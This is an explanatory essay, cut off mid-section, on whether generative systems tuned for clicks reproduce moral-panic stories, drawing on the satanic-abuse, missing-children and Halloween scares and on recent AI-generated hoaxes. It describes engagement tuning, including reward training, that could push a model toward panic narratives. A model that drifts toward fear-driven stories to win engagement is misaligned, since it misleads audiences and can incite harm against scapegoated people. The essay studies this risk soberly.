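# Do generative systems tuned for engagement reproduce moral-panic stories?

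## What is a moral panic, and what would it mean for an AI system to rediscover one?

A moral panic is a wave of public concern about a supposed threat to society's values, out of proportion to the evidence for it. The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term its modern meaning around 1970. Researchers have since applied it to the hunt for communists in 1950s America, to alarm over comic books and video games, and to the scares over satanic child abuse and missing children in the 1980s. The stories told during these panics are quite similar. Generative systems, which create text, pictures and video on request, can now produce such stories in minutes.

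On 16 October 2026, for example, an account on X posted a 12-second video of four fake photographs. They show likenesses of Bill Gates, the Clintons and the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in a dungeon, among goats and people in robes, with what look like three bound bodies under sheets on the floor. In the caption, the account described the pictures as leaks from satanic rituals on Epstein's island and blamed a "Luciferian pedo death-cult" that supposedly runs the world. Apart from the famous people, this is the satanic-abuse story of the 1980s. According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), Google's detection tool found the company's invisible watermark in all four images. One shows Stephen Hawking, who died in March 2018, in a red robe at a gathering that another image's datestamp places in October 2019.

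Someone may have asked an image tool for that story because they believed it, or because similar posts had drawn views. The second possibility raises the more general question of whether engagement tuning pulls a system's output back towards panic stories, and how reliably. An engagement signal is a record of what an audience did with content: clicks, watch time, likes, shares, comments, or a choice between two versions. Engagement tuning is any process that changes a generative system's output so that it scores higher on such a signal.

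Plenty of engagement bait contains no panic story. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes AI-made videos of people saving dogs from railway tracks. Many of the videos seem designed to get clicks from animal lovers. They are examples of AI slop, which is AI-generated content that producers make cheaply and in bulk to attract attention. Fact-checkers look for false posts, often alarming ones, so we can't tell from their reports whether most AI slop contains a panic story.

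### Cohen's stages and the five criteria

In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), Cohen studied the British reaction to fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside resorts in the mid-1960s. The fights were real, but he argued that they were no different from the brawls other young people had got into throughout the 1950s, at similar resorts and after football matches, so the reaction needed explaining.

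Cohen described a moral panic as a sequence. People come to see some condition or group as a threat. The mass media amplify the threat in simple, symbolic terms, and public anxiety rises. Then editors, clergy, politicians and accredited experts pronounce on the problem and offer remedies, which may include new laws. Finally the condition disappears, drops out of view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Cohen called the people blamed for the threat folk devils. Those who press for recognition of the threat and for action are known as moral entrepreneurs. He gave the press a large part in the process, since it exaggerated what people had done, predicted worse to come, and turned a word or an object into a sign of danger. In a moral panic, he wrote, "the untypical is made typical". The British public distrusted the newspapers' version at first but later accepted it.

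A sequence is hard to use as a test, because a researcher can nearly always find something that looks like each stage. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, in *Moral Panics* (1994), proposed five criteria instead:

- Concern: people worry more than before about what some group does, and the worry appears in polls, press coverage or lobbying.
- Hostility: they come to regard the group as an enemy of respectable society.
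- Consensus: a fair number of people, in the whole society or in some definite part of it, accept that the threat is real and that the group is to blame.
- Disproportion: the concern exceeds what the actual harm would warrant.
- Volatility: the episode flares up quickly and tends to die down the same way.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that the whole concept of a moral panic depends on disproportion. Without it, the other four criteria would fit a justified public outcry just as well.

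### The dispute over the label

Calling a reaction disproportionate requires a measure of the real threat and a standard for a fitting reaction. Critics say that nobody has such a standard, and that often nobody has measured the threat either. The label then becomes a way for sociologists to call other people's worries silly. The criminologist Yvonne Jewkes complained in 2004 that moral panic research fails to separate crimes that rightly offend people from campaigns that demonise a minority. Bill Thompson and Andy Williams went further in 2013. They cited mothers who had protested peacefully and lawfully against the rehousing of sex offenders on their estate, and argued that the theorists and liberal journalists who had demonised these mothers were behaving as irrationally as any tabloid.

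The objection is reasonable when it comes to children, because some of the abuse that people once found hard to believe turned out to be real. Priests did abuse children, and so did Jeffrey Epstein. Anyone who had dismissed every accusation against him as another satanic panic would have been wrong.

The usual reply is to narrow the charge. Cohen allowed that the underlying problem may be real, but he objected to claims that overstate how serious, widespread, typical or inevitable the harm is. Some of those claims can be checked against records. In August 2026 a story blamed three men for kidnapping 163 missing children in Florida, but Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that each man faced charges involving individual victims. A year earlier, dozens of TikTok videos alleged mass child abductions across Virginia, and a singer with 144 million Instagram followers joined in. State police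 told reporters they were not investigating any mass kidnapper, according to Axios' *viral tiktoks of virginia kidnappings and serial killer spark panic* (2025). We can see that these claims went beyond the facts without a theory of how much worry is appropriate.

This reply works for counts and named events. It is much less useful for judging how frightened a parent in Virginia should have been, and the critics seem to be right on that point. The narrow version is mostly enough for studying generated posts, because a post consists of claims that a researcher can check one at a time.

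A separate criticism is that the theory belongs to an age of a few newspapers and broadcasters. Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton argued in 1995 that media had multiplied so far that folk devils could find defenders, make their own media and fight back, which made the success of any moral crusade much less certain. Walsh (2020), in *Social media and moral panics*, instead gives reasons to expect more panics and fiercer ones. Social media can themselves be the object of a panic, when adults fear what the platforms do to the young. They also make other panics more likely by sorting users into like-minded groups and favouring posts that provoke strong emotion. Ordinary users can use them to start a panic without any newspaper, and organised groups can push one with fake accounts and precisely targeted messages. Walsh calls the article exploratory and relies on other researchers' case studies,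 without counting panics before and after the arrival of social media.

### Six tropes and how to score them

Testing whether tuned output drifts towards panic stories requires a way to recognise them. A panic trope is a story element that recurs across moral panics, and six of them cover most cases. They overlap with what Benjamin Radford, who writes about online scares such as the Momo Challenge, noticed in modern panics: an evil stranger who manipulates the innocent, and a hidden world of anonymous evil people.

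Here is an invented post: "Forty-one children have gone missing from Marsh County since June. The men in the grey vans don't work alone. The sheriff knows and has said nothing. Keep your kids inside and share this before it disappears."

| Trope | What earns the point | The Marsh County post |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent victim | Someone blameless who cannot easily resist | Yes, the children |
| Folk devil | A person or group cast as the cause of the threat | Yes, the men in the vans |
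| Hidden network | Culprits who act together in secret | Yes, they "don't work alone" |
| Inflated number | A count larger than the record supports | Depends on the record |
| Failing institution | Police, courts, press or officials who ignore or hide the harm | Yes, the sheriff |
| Call to act | An instruction to the audience | Yes, keep children in and share |

The post scores five on its wording alone. Suppose the county's register lists 41 reports since June, and 38 of them concern teenagers who were home within a week. The number of reports is then accurate, but most readers would take it as the number of kidnappings, which would be badly inflated. The post therefore scores six.

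Real posts are harder to score. The Epstein ritual video has victims, folk devils and a secret cult, and a generous scorer could count "Wake up people" as a call to act, but it gives no number. Scorers could disagree about whether a cult that runs the world counts as a failing institution, so two people should score each post separately and report how often they agree. *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (Theodosiou, 2026) examines a fake picture of an old couple whom robbers had supposedly stripped to their underwear during French protests that October. The picture has a victim and an implied folk devil but few of the other elements.

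Sarah Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, traced a fake police video to Google's AI. In it, an officer rescues a kidnapped boy at Orlando airport. The clip has a victim and two named kidnappers, but the institution, here the police, succeeds. A story about a frightened dog on a railway line might score one point, for the dog's innocence.

A story with only a victim and a culprit is an ordinary crime report. It becomes a panic story when another element, usually the network or the inflated number, makes the one case represent many. A story can score high and still be true; an accurate newspaper report about abuse in the priesthood could earn five of the six points, all except the one for an inflated number. The checklist measures only form, so the story's claims have to be checked separately against the record.

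### Panic stories and moral panics

A panic story is a text, picture or video, while a moral panic is something that happens among people. Most panic stories are forgotten without causing a panic, but an old one can suddenly lead to violence.

In August 2026 paramedics picked up a patient in Recea-Cristur, a village in Transylvania, and set off for the hospital in Cluj-Napoca. A car blocked the road, and villagers attacked the ambulance with axes, clubs and stones. They had come to believe from TikTok that ambulances were dangerous, in a version of the rumour that crews steal children, as Bernama reported in *Fake News on TikTok Leads Transylvanian Villagers To Attack Ambulance* (2026). The hospital expected the driver's eye injury to take three months to heal, and a court remanded seven people in custody for 30 days. Gherasim (2018), in *Writer attacked by mob who mistook her van for mythical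 'black ambulance'*, had already described a popular legend about black ambulances that hunt for children and sell their organs to rich buyers in western Europe. The mob had attacked a writer who was touring villages with books in a converted ambulance.

It is unclear whether AI contributed to the 2026 attack. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI-Generated Misinformation Sparks Violent Attack on Ambulance Crew in Romania* (2026), attributes the attack to AI-generated images and videos, but its summary is machine-written. Bernama's report mentions only a fake news item on TikTok. The legend had already led to an attack on a writer in 2018, before people could easily make such videos.

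Much of what turned the story into an attack did not come from any video. Bernama notes that Romania's poorer communities have long distrusted government agencies. Afterwards, officials directed their response at the platform. The deputy prime minister, who wanted legislation, wrote, "Ambulances do not steal children, but TikTok steals brains." The defence minister pressed parliament to move a stalled disinformation bill, and the mayor of Cluj-Napoca asked for stricter control of algorithms, according to Dan, in *The "ambulance" case brings back the need for a law against disinformation*. Walsh's idea of social media as an object of anxiety fits this response rather well, though it would be hard to call the alarm baseless when a driver was in surgery.

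A generative system can produce only the story part of a moral panic. Concern, hostility, consensus and volatility are facts about a population, so reading a model's output cannot reveal them. Disproportion is a partial exception, because anyone can check a false number in the text. If an experiment finds more panic stories in a model's output, researchers still need separate evidence about audiences to show that the stories frighten anyone.

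### Three routes of engagement tuning

The simplest route is copying, where a person sees what did well and makes more of it. This doesn't require AI. Alt News' *Selling fear for YouTube views* (2019) documented staged child-kidnapping videos that went viral in India while mobs were beating strangers over rumours of such kidnappings. A generative system makes copying easier, because the producer can look at last week's most-watched clip and ask for ten like it. The producer does the tuning by choosing prompts, without changing the model.

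Selection among drafts works differently. Suppose the owner of a page asks a model for fifty captions for a picture, shows each to a few hundred people and publishes the one that gets the most clicks. If three of the fifty hint at a kidnapping and one of those wins, the wider public sees only that caption, even though just 6% of the model's captions hinted at a kidnapping. Political campaigns worked this way before they had language models. Walsh cites an estimate that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign put out over 6 million distinct online ads, at times with more than 200,000 variations of a single message, and describes such campaigning as a continuous experiment on the audience.

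Training changes the model itself. A developer turns the engagement signal into a reward, a number that training is designed to increase, and adjusts the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. After that, nobody has to sift through fifty drafts, because the first one already tends toward what the audience preferred. Users who never wanted that tendency get it too. A page owner who gets tired of kidnapping captions can drop the test and get the old mixture back the same afternoon, but undoing training takes more training or an earlier copy of the model.

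All of these differ from ranking. A ranking system, such as the one behind Facebook's news feed, chooses which existing posts a user sees and writes nothing. Ranking still affects the tuning, because even a good post collects few clicks if the system shows it to few people. A producer or developer who tunes on clicks is therefore tuning partly on how the system ranks posts.

### Recall, amplification and convergence

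"Rediscovery" could mean any of three things, and they need quite different evidence.

Recall is the repetition of a known panic story. To show it, a researcher needs only an output and an earlier source that it matches. It is also the least interesting finding, since a model trained on accounts of the satanic-abuse scare can presumably retell them on request. People often do the recalling themselves. In August 2026, an X user passed off a video with scenes of a cannibal feast as material from the Epstein files. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced the scenes to photographs from the production of a fake horror trailer and to AI clips that a TikTok creator had derived from those photographs. Each step copied earlier material, and the false caption was added at the end.

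Amplification means that the model produces panic stories more often after tuning than before. Measuring it requires the base distribution, which is the range of outputs the model gives before any engagement tuning and how often it gives each. Suppose an untuned model, asked a thousand times for a post about local news, writes four panic stories, and after tuning on clicks it writes sixty. This counts as amplification if the prompts were the same and the scorers did not know which model wrote each post. It would still be worth tuning a second copy for something else, such as clarity, to check whether any tuning at all makes the prose more lurid. If stories about dog rescues also became fifteen times as common, the audience would seem to like drama in general rather than panic stories in particular.

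The strongest claim is convergence, in which a model under pressure for engagement arrives at the structure of a panic story with new content. For example, prompts might describe an invented island where people disagree over a dye for fishing nets. If the tuned model keeps adding a secret ring of dyers, a count of poisoned children and a harbour master who looks away, and the untuned model seldom does, then the tuned model has produced the structure without an old story to repeat. A sceptic could answer that the model has copied a template from its training text and changed the nouns. Ruling that out would require a model trained on text with panic stories removed, which would be hard to achieve because such stories appear in news archives, novels and film plots. An easier check is to tune several models whose base distributions differ widely and see whether they all arrive at the same few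 tropes.

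## What did the satanic panic and the stranger-danger scare have in common?

In the 1980s Americans became frightened of satanic cults and of strangers who kidnap children. The two scares overlapped, and some campaigners moved from one to the other. They had warned that paedophiles were snatching 50,000 children a year. Kenneth Lanning, the FBI's specialist in the sexual victimisation of children, dealt with both scares as they happened. He writes in *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse* (1992) that when the claim collapsed, many of these campaigners decided they had been "wrong only about who was doing the kidnapping". They kept the figure of 50,000 but now blamed satanists.

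### The satanic panic begins

In 1980 the Canadian psychiatrist Lawrence Pazder and his patient Michelle Smith published *Michelle Remembers*, an account of memories Smith had supposedly recovered in therapy. She said a cult had tortured her when she was five, caged her with live snakes and abused her for 81 days straight in a ritual to summon Satan. Her father and sisters contradicted the story, and a school yearbook shows her looking healthy in a month she had supposedly spent locked in a basement. The press rarely questioned any of it, according to Pacific Standard's *Conviction of Things Not Seen*. The hardcover and paperback rights alone earned the pair more than $340,000, and Oprah Winfrey had Smith on her show as late as 1989. Pazder later lectured police officers and advised on other cases.

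One of those cases was the McMartin preschool in Manhattan Beach, California. In August 1983 a mother told police that a teacher there, Ray Buckey, had molested her two-year-old son. The police wrote to about 200 families, named Buckey as a suspect and asked parents to question their children. Social workers interviewed several hundred current and former pupils and concluded that most were victims. The children's stories grew to include slaughtered animals, secret tunnels and rituals. Parents dug under the school to look for the tunnels (Yuhas, 2021, *It's Time to Revisit the Satanic Panic*). In March 1984 a grand jury charged seven people, including Buckey's mother, sister and grandmother.

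Prosecutors dropped the charges against five of the seven defendants in 1986, and the district attorney called the evidence "incredibly weak", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit in McMartin Case*. In January 1990 a jury acquitted Buckey and his mother on 52 counts but could not agree on 13 others. Prosecutors tried Buckey again on eight of those, and the second jury also deadlocked. Nobody was convicted. By then Buckey had spent five years in jail, and the Los Angeles Times' *A Mistrial for Buckey* put the cost to taxpayers at $14 million.

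### How interviewers drew out the stories

Many of the McMartin children at first said nothing had happened. The interviewers told them what other children had supposedly revealed, praised those who made accusations and pressed those who did not. *Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (2006) compared a total of 54 interviews from the two cases and from an ordinary child-protection service. Suggestive techniques were much more common in the McMartin and Michaels interviews.

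Garven, Wood and colleagues (1998), in *More than suggestion*, tested questioning techniques taken from the McMartin transcripts. They sent a visitor into preschool classrooms and later asked the children about bad things he had not done. The 36 children questioned with the McMartin techniques agreed with 58% of the false accusations, compared with 17% for the 30 children asked simple suggestive questions.

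A follow-up experiment, *Allegations of wrongdoing* (2000), tested two of the techniques separately in interviews with 120 children aged five to seven. Praise for accusing answers raised false allegations from 12% to 35%. For fantastic events, such as a helicopter trip away from the school, it raised them from 5% to 52%. This use of praise is probably the closest parallel to engagement tuning in the whole episode, although the audience was a single adult. For ethical reasons, the experiments did not involve sexual abuse, so we can't use them to determine which McMartin accusations were false.

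In *Characteristics and Sources of Allegations of Ritualistic Child Abuse*, Goodman, Qin and colleagues asked children aged three to sixteen about devils, hell, horror films and occult symbols. Even some three-year-olds knew that the devil kills people, but no child described satanic sexual abuse. The one who came closest was sixteen. The researchers concluded that children were unlikely to invent such stories unaided, though they could not say whether an interviewer might build one from the fragments that children did know. Together with the interviewing experiments, this makes it likely that adults supplied much of the story in children's allegations of satanic abuse.

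### Seminars and television

Police officers and therapists learned the story at training seminars. Lanning describes events of one to three days, often with the same speakers, that lumped together heavy metal music, *Dungeons and Dragons*, teenage vandalism, grave robbery and human sacrifice. Some speakers added a conspiracy theory in which satanists were responsible for Hitler, abortion and Watergate. Anyone could check that teenagers had sprayed a pentagram on a wall, and this made the rest seem documented too. The handouts were photocopies of photocopies, frequently with no author, and they listed anywhere from 8 to 110 satanic holidays. At one conference Lanning watched more than 100 people copy down a list of 29 symptoms of satanic abuse in preschoolers, including a preoccupation with urine and faeces, which is common at the age of four.

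Speakers also showed tapes of tabloid television as evidence. Lanning noticed that officers who normally laughed at such programmes, and knew how badly the media reported their own cases, accepted them when the subject was Satan. A programme could therefore influence an investigation, which would then give television something new to report.

The Los Angeles station KABC broke the McMartin story on 2 February 1984, at the start of a "sweeps" month, when stations run their most eye-catching material because the ratings set local advertising prices (*Reporter's Early Exclusives Triggered a Media Frenzy*, Los Angeles Times, 1990). The timing suggests that KABC may have run the story for ratings, but does not prove it. National coverage followed within weeks. *Primetime Satan* (Sobrino, Díaz and de Unanue, 2026) found that evening-news coverage of the panic peaked in 1984, at 22 segments across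 the three networks, and had almost vanished by November 1988.

Entertainment television continued to air stories about satanic crime. On 25 October 1988 NBC broadcast Geraldo Rivera's two-hour special *Devil Worship: Exposing Satan's Underground*, in which its news division had no part. About 19.8 million homes watched, a third of those with a television on at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cauldron Boils Over Geraldo's 'Devil Worship'*. It was the fifth most-watched programme of the week. Two weeks later the network scheduled a segment of *Unsolved Mysteries* on whether the serial killer David Berkowitz had belonged to a satanic murder cult, a possibility Rivera had also raised.

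### What the investigations found

Lanning had advised on several hundred cases by 1992, and at first he tended to believe the accusers. He changed his mind as the claims multiplied and no physical evidence turned up. Police had dug where witnesses said the bodies were and found none. Believers said that the cults used portable ovens, hid corpses beneath legitimate graves or employed their own mortician. The United States had about 23,000 known murders a year, so 50,000 sacrifices a year would mean that satanists killed more than twice as many people as all other murderers. It would also mean that no conspirator had ever fallen out with the others and gone to the police.

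The believers' best argument was that people who had never met told the same story. Lanning replied that people who say aliens abducted them also give matching descriptions. He listed ways a story could spread, including television, survivor groups, therapists who used hypnosis, and the seminars. Some believers accused him of being a satanist who had infiltrated the FBI, which let them count his doubts as further proof.

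The national survey by Goodman and colleagues went to clinicians, prosecutors, social services and police. Newspapers described it as a study of 12,000 accusations, but its findings about evidence come from detailed questionnaires covering fewer than 1,500 ritual cases, so the larger figure overstates how many accusations were closely examined. Only 36% of clinicians and 22% of agencies returned a usable postcard at the first stage.

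Within those limits, the study found that a very small group of clinicians accounted for most of the reports. One psychologist claimed 2,000 cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds No Proof of Child Abuse by Satanists*. Adults who said they had survived ritual abuse told the most extreme stories. A third of their cases included acts such as cannibalism, and 28% included the breeding of babies for sacrifice. The researchers found no hard evidence of cults that passed such practices down the generations. They found a few abusers, alone or in pairs, who had used satanic themes, and much better evidence of abuse by clergy and by parents trying to drive out the devil.

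Clinicians overwhelmingly believed their clients anyway. In the part of the study on repressed memories, the clinicians' belief in the ritual elements varied with the number of bizarre features and the age at which the abuse had supposedly begun, but not with the evidence for those elements.

### Cheit's objection

Ross Cheit, a political scientist at Brown University, argued in *The Witch-Hunt Narrative* (2014) that the debunkers had also told too simple a story. After years of studying trial records, he concluded that many of the cases called witch-hunts included credible evidence of abuse that later writers had left out. Even in the McMartin case, he thought the early suspicion of Ray Buckey was reasonable, though he saw little basis for the charges against most of the women. His examples include the Country Walk case, near Miami, in which a court convicted Frank Fuster in 1985 and a laboratory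 test had indicated gonorrhoea in Fuster's young son.

In 2017, critics including the journalist Debbie Nathan and James Wood, a psychologist who worked on the interviewing experiments, replied that Cheit had himself misread or omitted important parts of the record. They particularly disputed the medical evidence. In 1988, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control had reported rechecking children's samples that laboratories had labelled gonorrhoea and finding that about a third contained other bacteria.

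Cheit's general point holds up against some of these replies. Several McMartin jurors said afterwards that they believed someone had molested children at the school, but that the prosecution had not proved it was the Buckeys, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Not Guilty!*. Lanning thought that most people who alleged ritual abuse had suffered some kind of abuse or trauma. In the agency survey, ritual cases ended in conviction almost as often as other religion-related cases. Many of them may have involved real abuse, or juries may have convicted on weak evidence, and the survey doesn't show which.

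None of this makes the cult claims credible, because the ones investigators could test across the country, about an organised network and tens of thousands of murders, failed badly. But calling the episode a panic doesn't settle whether a particular teacher abused a particular child. Lanning was angry that some abusers were going free because prosecutors could not prove they were devil worshippers.

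### The missing children

The stranger-danger scare also began with real children. Etan Patz, aged six, disappeared on his way to the school bus in Manhattan on 25 May 1979. Adam Walsh, also six, vanished from a department store in Hollywood, Florida, in July 1981, and searchers found his severed head two weeks later. His father, John Walsh, became the best-known campaigner for a national response. Congress passed the Missing Children Act in 1982. A television film about Adam's case, *Adam*, drew an estimated 38 to 50 million viewers in October 1983. A second law in 1984 led to a national centre for missing children. Dairies began printing children's photographs on milk cartons.

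Campaigners repeatedly said that 1.5 million American children went missing every year. The sociologist Joel Best analyzed their argument in *Rhetoric in Claims-Making* (1987). The campaigners usually opened with a horrifying case, such as Adam Walsh's. Then they defined a missing child as almost anyone under eighteen whose parents did not know where they were, for any reason and any length of time, and gave the total for that whole category. Most of the 1.5 million were runaways, and many of the rest were with a divorced parent. An audience that had just heard about Adam naturally pictured 1.5 million cases like his.

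In May 1985, Diana Griego and Louis Kilzer of the *Denver Post* reported that roughly 95% of missing children were runaways, most of whom came home within days, and that custody disputes explained most of the others. Each year the FBI was investigating only several dozen kidnappings of children by strangers. The newspaper won a Pulitzer Prize for the work.

Better numbers came in 1990 from the first National Incidence Studies, known as NISMART, which the Justice Department had commissioned. The researchers surveyed households and police records and gave separate estimates for 1988:

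| What had happened | Estimated children |
|---|---|
| Ran away | 450,700 |
| Lost, injured or missing for another reason | 438,200 |
| Taken or kept by a relative | 354,100 |
| Thrown out or refused a return home | 127,100 |
| Abducted by a non-relative, in the legal sense | 3,200 to 4,600 |

The last row includes cases in which someone forced a child to move a short distance during an assault. The researchers classed 200 to 300 of the cases in that row as "stereotypical" kidnappings, in which a stranger or slight acquaintance kept the child overnight, took the child at least 50 miles, demanded a ransom, meant to keep the child or committed murder. About half of these victims were teenagers.

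The researchers warned against adding the rows, because they describe different problems and some children appear in more than one. Adding them anyway gives about 1.37 million, which is close to the campaigners' figure, but at most about one child in 4,500 had gone through anything like what happened to Adam Walsh. The campaigners' total was therefore not absurd as a count of everything "missing" could mean, but it was far too high as a count of what people took it to mean, like the figure for Marsh County in the invented post. The separate claim of 50,000 abductions by strangers can't be defended this way, since it was at least 160 times the estimate for stereotypical kidnappings.

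### Halloween sadism

Best had already studied a smaller scare, about strangers giving children poisoned sweets or apples with blades inside. For *The Razor Blade in the Apple* (1985), he and Gerald Horiuchi searched newspapers from 1958 into the early 1980s and found 76 alleged incidents. Many were hoaxes, often by the children themselves, and no stranger had killed or seriously hurt a child in this way.

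Two deaths had looked like cases of strangers poisoning Halloween sweets. In 1970 a five-year-old in Detroit died after getting into his uncle's heroin, and his family tried to blame the sweets. In 1974 a Texas father, Ronald O'Bryan, murdered his son with cyanide in a sweet to collect the insurance. The danger in both cases came from the family, not from the neighbours parents had been warned about. Reports of tampering clustered around 1970 and again in 1982, just after someone in the Chicago area had killed seven people by poisoning Tylenol capsules. The 1982 reports suggest that a real crime can revive an old fear about a different one.

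### The three scares on the checklist

| Trope | Satanic cults | Missing children | Halloween sadism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent victim | Preschool children | Young children | Trick-or-treaters |
| Folk devil | Satanists, day-care staff | The predatory stranger | The anonymous neighbour |
| Hidden network | Yes, a national cult | Only in some versions | No |
| Inflated number | 50,000 sacrifices a year | 50,000 taken by strangers; 1.5 million missing | Usually no count |
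| Failing institution | Police and mayors who belong to the cult | Police who are slow to search | No |
| Call to act | Learn the symptoms, question your child | Fingerprint your child, study the photographs | Inspect the sweets |
| Score | 6 | 5 | 3 |

These scores overstate how well the two scares fit the pattern. They combine claims made by many people over several years, and a single article or broadcast would usually score lower. The checklist also draws on panics like these, so it was bound to fit them fairly well. In a better test, someone who did not know its purpose would score a random sample of news stories about children from the same years.

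The differences between the scares are perhaps more useful than the similarities. In the missing-children story, the police are negligent, a problem that new laws and a computer database can fix. In the satanic story, the police may belong to the cult, so an official denial only deepens suspicion. The Halloween scare lasted for decades without a network, a statistic or a corrupt sheriff. It needed only a threat that could come from any house on the street, a feature missing from the checklist.

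All three stories also put the danger outside the home, which Lanning thought was a large part of their appeal. During the 1970s Americans had started to learn that most abusers are relatives or people the family trusts, and a stranger or a cult member was much easier to face. The cult story also appealed to parents because nobody could blame them for failing to stop an organisation with lookouts and informers everywhere.

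In *Moral Panic* (1998), the historian Philip Jenkins traced an earlier American alarm over "sexual psychopaths" from the late 1930s into the 1950s, then a calmer period, and then the fears of the late 1970s and 1980s. Over that time, the popular image of the offender changed from a monster to a rather pathetic misfit and back. Jenkins saw no sign that offenders' behaviour had changed to match, so he looked for the explanation in politics, the professions and the interests of those who pressed the issue.

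### What ratings explain and what they don't

These stories clearly drew audiences. They sold a book, suited a sweeps month and put Rivera just behind *60 Minutes* in the ratings. Audience figures may also have affected which claims went on the air. Some claims that reached the public involved very large numbers of victims. According to Retro Report's *Anatomy of a Panic*, a woman in a 1990 CBS report said that 1,400 children had been ritually abused in one community. Christianity Today's *Memories of Satanic Ritual Abuse* cites reports of more than 100,000 adult survivors.

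But large audiences did not always bring in advertising money. Rivera's special may have cost NBC $500,000 in lost advertising, according to one network source. It carried only 14 commercials, including two for the *National Enquirer* and three for horror films, and NBC filled the gaps with 22 promotions for its own shows. Of the 440 people who phoned the network, 311 complained. An executive who looked only at the ratings would have ordered another special, but the lost advertising and the complaints were reasons not to. Audiences also followed the news when a scare collapsed. Times Mirror (1990) found that the McMartin acquittals were among the four most closely followed news stories of January 1990.

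Only one study here tries to measure the effect of exposure, and it looks at voting. Sobrino and colleagues compared 176 television markets and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote held up better in 1988 where NBC had a stronger prime-time audience. The difference between typical high and low markets was about half a percentage point. Being close to a ritual-abuse prosecution was associated with a larger difference, about 1.2 points. If both estimates are right, a nearby trial mattered more than the network's reach. But strong NBC markets also saw more of everything else on NBC, which could explain the first difference. Both differences also disappear when markets are compared only with others in the same state. Sobrino and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, which is possible, but the result is too fragile to rely on heavily.

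In the McMartin case, parents, police and social workers obtained the accusations before television covered them. The police letter went out in September 1983, and the interviews were under way that autumn, months before the KABC broadcast. Each new interview supplied more testimony. Television spread the accusations and probably encouraged similar ones elsewhere, but it did not produce them. Prosecutors and judges then kept the case going for six years, long after network news coverage had faded.

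The professionals also benefited. Mother Jones' *Devil's Advocates* (1993) described recovered satanic memories as a lot of business for therapists, and Lanning called ritual abuse a growth industry, with speaking fees, tapes and television appearances for the experts. Many others were sincere. Campaigners for missing children wanted Congress to act, and a large figure for the number of missing children helped their case regardless of television ratings. Reporters had less excuse for accepting the claims. The media critic David Shaw found, in a series that the American Journalism Review quotes, that most reporters who covered McMartin at length later regretted their lack of scepticism.

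Lanning answered his accusers partly by describing his incentives. He wrote that he could take no outside income and that the FBI paid him the same salary whether the number of abused children was one or one million.

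## Do clicks and shares favour panic stories?

Geraldo Rivera's 1988 special on devil worship drew a huge audience, but we can't tell how many people watched because of the satanists, since NBC never broadcast a version without them for comparison. Researchers can make such comparisons by changing one detail of a story and seeing whether more people pass it on. Websites do the same when they test two headlines for one article. People wrote the stories and headlines in these tests, so the results show what engagement signals reward when no generative system is involved.

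### What people retell

Urban legends spread for decades without a ranking system or an advertising budget. In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) proposed that these legends survive partly through "emotional selection", in which people pass on stories that reliably make listeners afraid, angry or disgusted, whether or not the stories are true. Their examples from the scares of the 1980s include poisoned Halloween sweets, which worried 60% of parents in a 1985 ABC News poll, and a rumour that linked Procter & Gamble to the Church of Satan.

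They tested disgust in three ways. First, they found that people were more willing to pass on legends that disgusted them more, even after allowing for how true the stories seemed. Second, they wrote more and less disgusting versions of a random sample of legends, and people preferred to pass on the most disgusting version. Third, they counted disgusting motifs, such as someone eating contaminated food, in legends on the web. Legends with more of these motifs had spread to more sites. The second study is the most convincing because it changed the disgust but kept the plot the same.

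Heath and colleagues also recount two rumours from the Detroit race riot of 1943, one that white sailors had thrown a black baby off a bridge and the other that black people had thrown a white baby off it. Both rumours had a baby as the innocent victim, but each side cast the other as the folk devil.

Emotional selection also acts on emotions other than fear, though. Heath found in 1996 that people pass on exaggerated good news about pleasant subjects as readily as exaggerated bad news about unpleasant ones. A chain letter that promised $1,000 from Bill Gates spread widely on the internet in 1997 and 1998.

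Psychologists often study threat using a transmission chain, in which one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. Researchers count which details survive. Some have since run these chains with language models instead of people. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* describes one experiment in which events that could have been good or bad turned bad as the story was retold. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* reports strong advantages for negative emotional details and survival-related information, but no advantage for gossip over other social information.

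It is less clear that people choose to pass such stories on when they don't have to remember them. Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015), in *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, asked 30 young adults which urban legends they would read and which they would pass on, and found no significant difference between legends about survival and those about social life. A study this small could easily have missed a modest preference.

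In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) compared retelling and sharing directly. He passed three short stories along 360 chains of three people. Half the chains for each story got a version with one negative, threatening or disgusting detail, and the other half got a neutral version. He then asked 1,200 other people whether they would share the same stories, either anonymously on a large site such as Reddit or with friends.

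| Added detail | Retelling in a chain | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Story survived better | Higher, both anonymously and with friends |
| Threatening | Story survived better | No clear difference |
| Disgusting | No clear difference | Lower anonymously, no clear difference with friends |

One plausible explanation is memory. People have to remember a story to retell it, and threats may be easier to remember, but they can share a post without remembering it. However, Acerbi used only one story for each kind of detail, and he asked participants what they would share rather than observing what they shared. The estimated effect of threat on sharing was positive but too uncertain to support a conclusion. His disgust result is also weaker evidence against Heath than it looks, because even the neutral version described a disease outbreak in a hospital.

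*Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* proposes that someone who passes on a warning looks more competent than someone who doesn't. If so, people might also share warnings to look competent, and a parent might post a kidnapping rumour without being particularly frightened by it.

### What people click

Upworthy, a website that promoted mostly uplifting stories through social media, had 80 million visitors in November 2013. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones on random groups of visitors. Upworthy was selecting among drafts in this way about ten years before a page owner could ask a language model to write them.

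Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, started with 22,743 of these tests. They registered their predictions before they saw the main data. After dropping tests in which the headline did not vary, they had 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines. Upworthy had shown these headlines 205 million times, and they had received about 2.8 million clicks.

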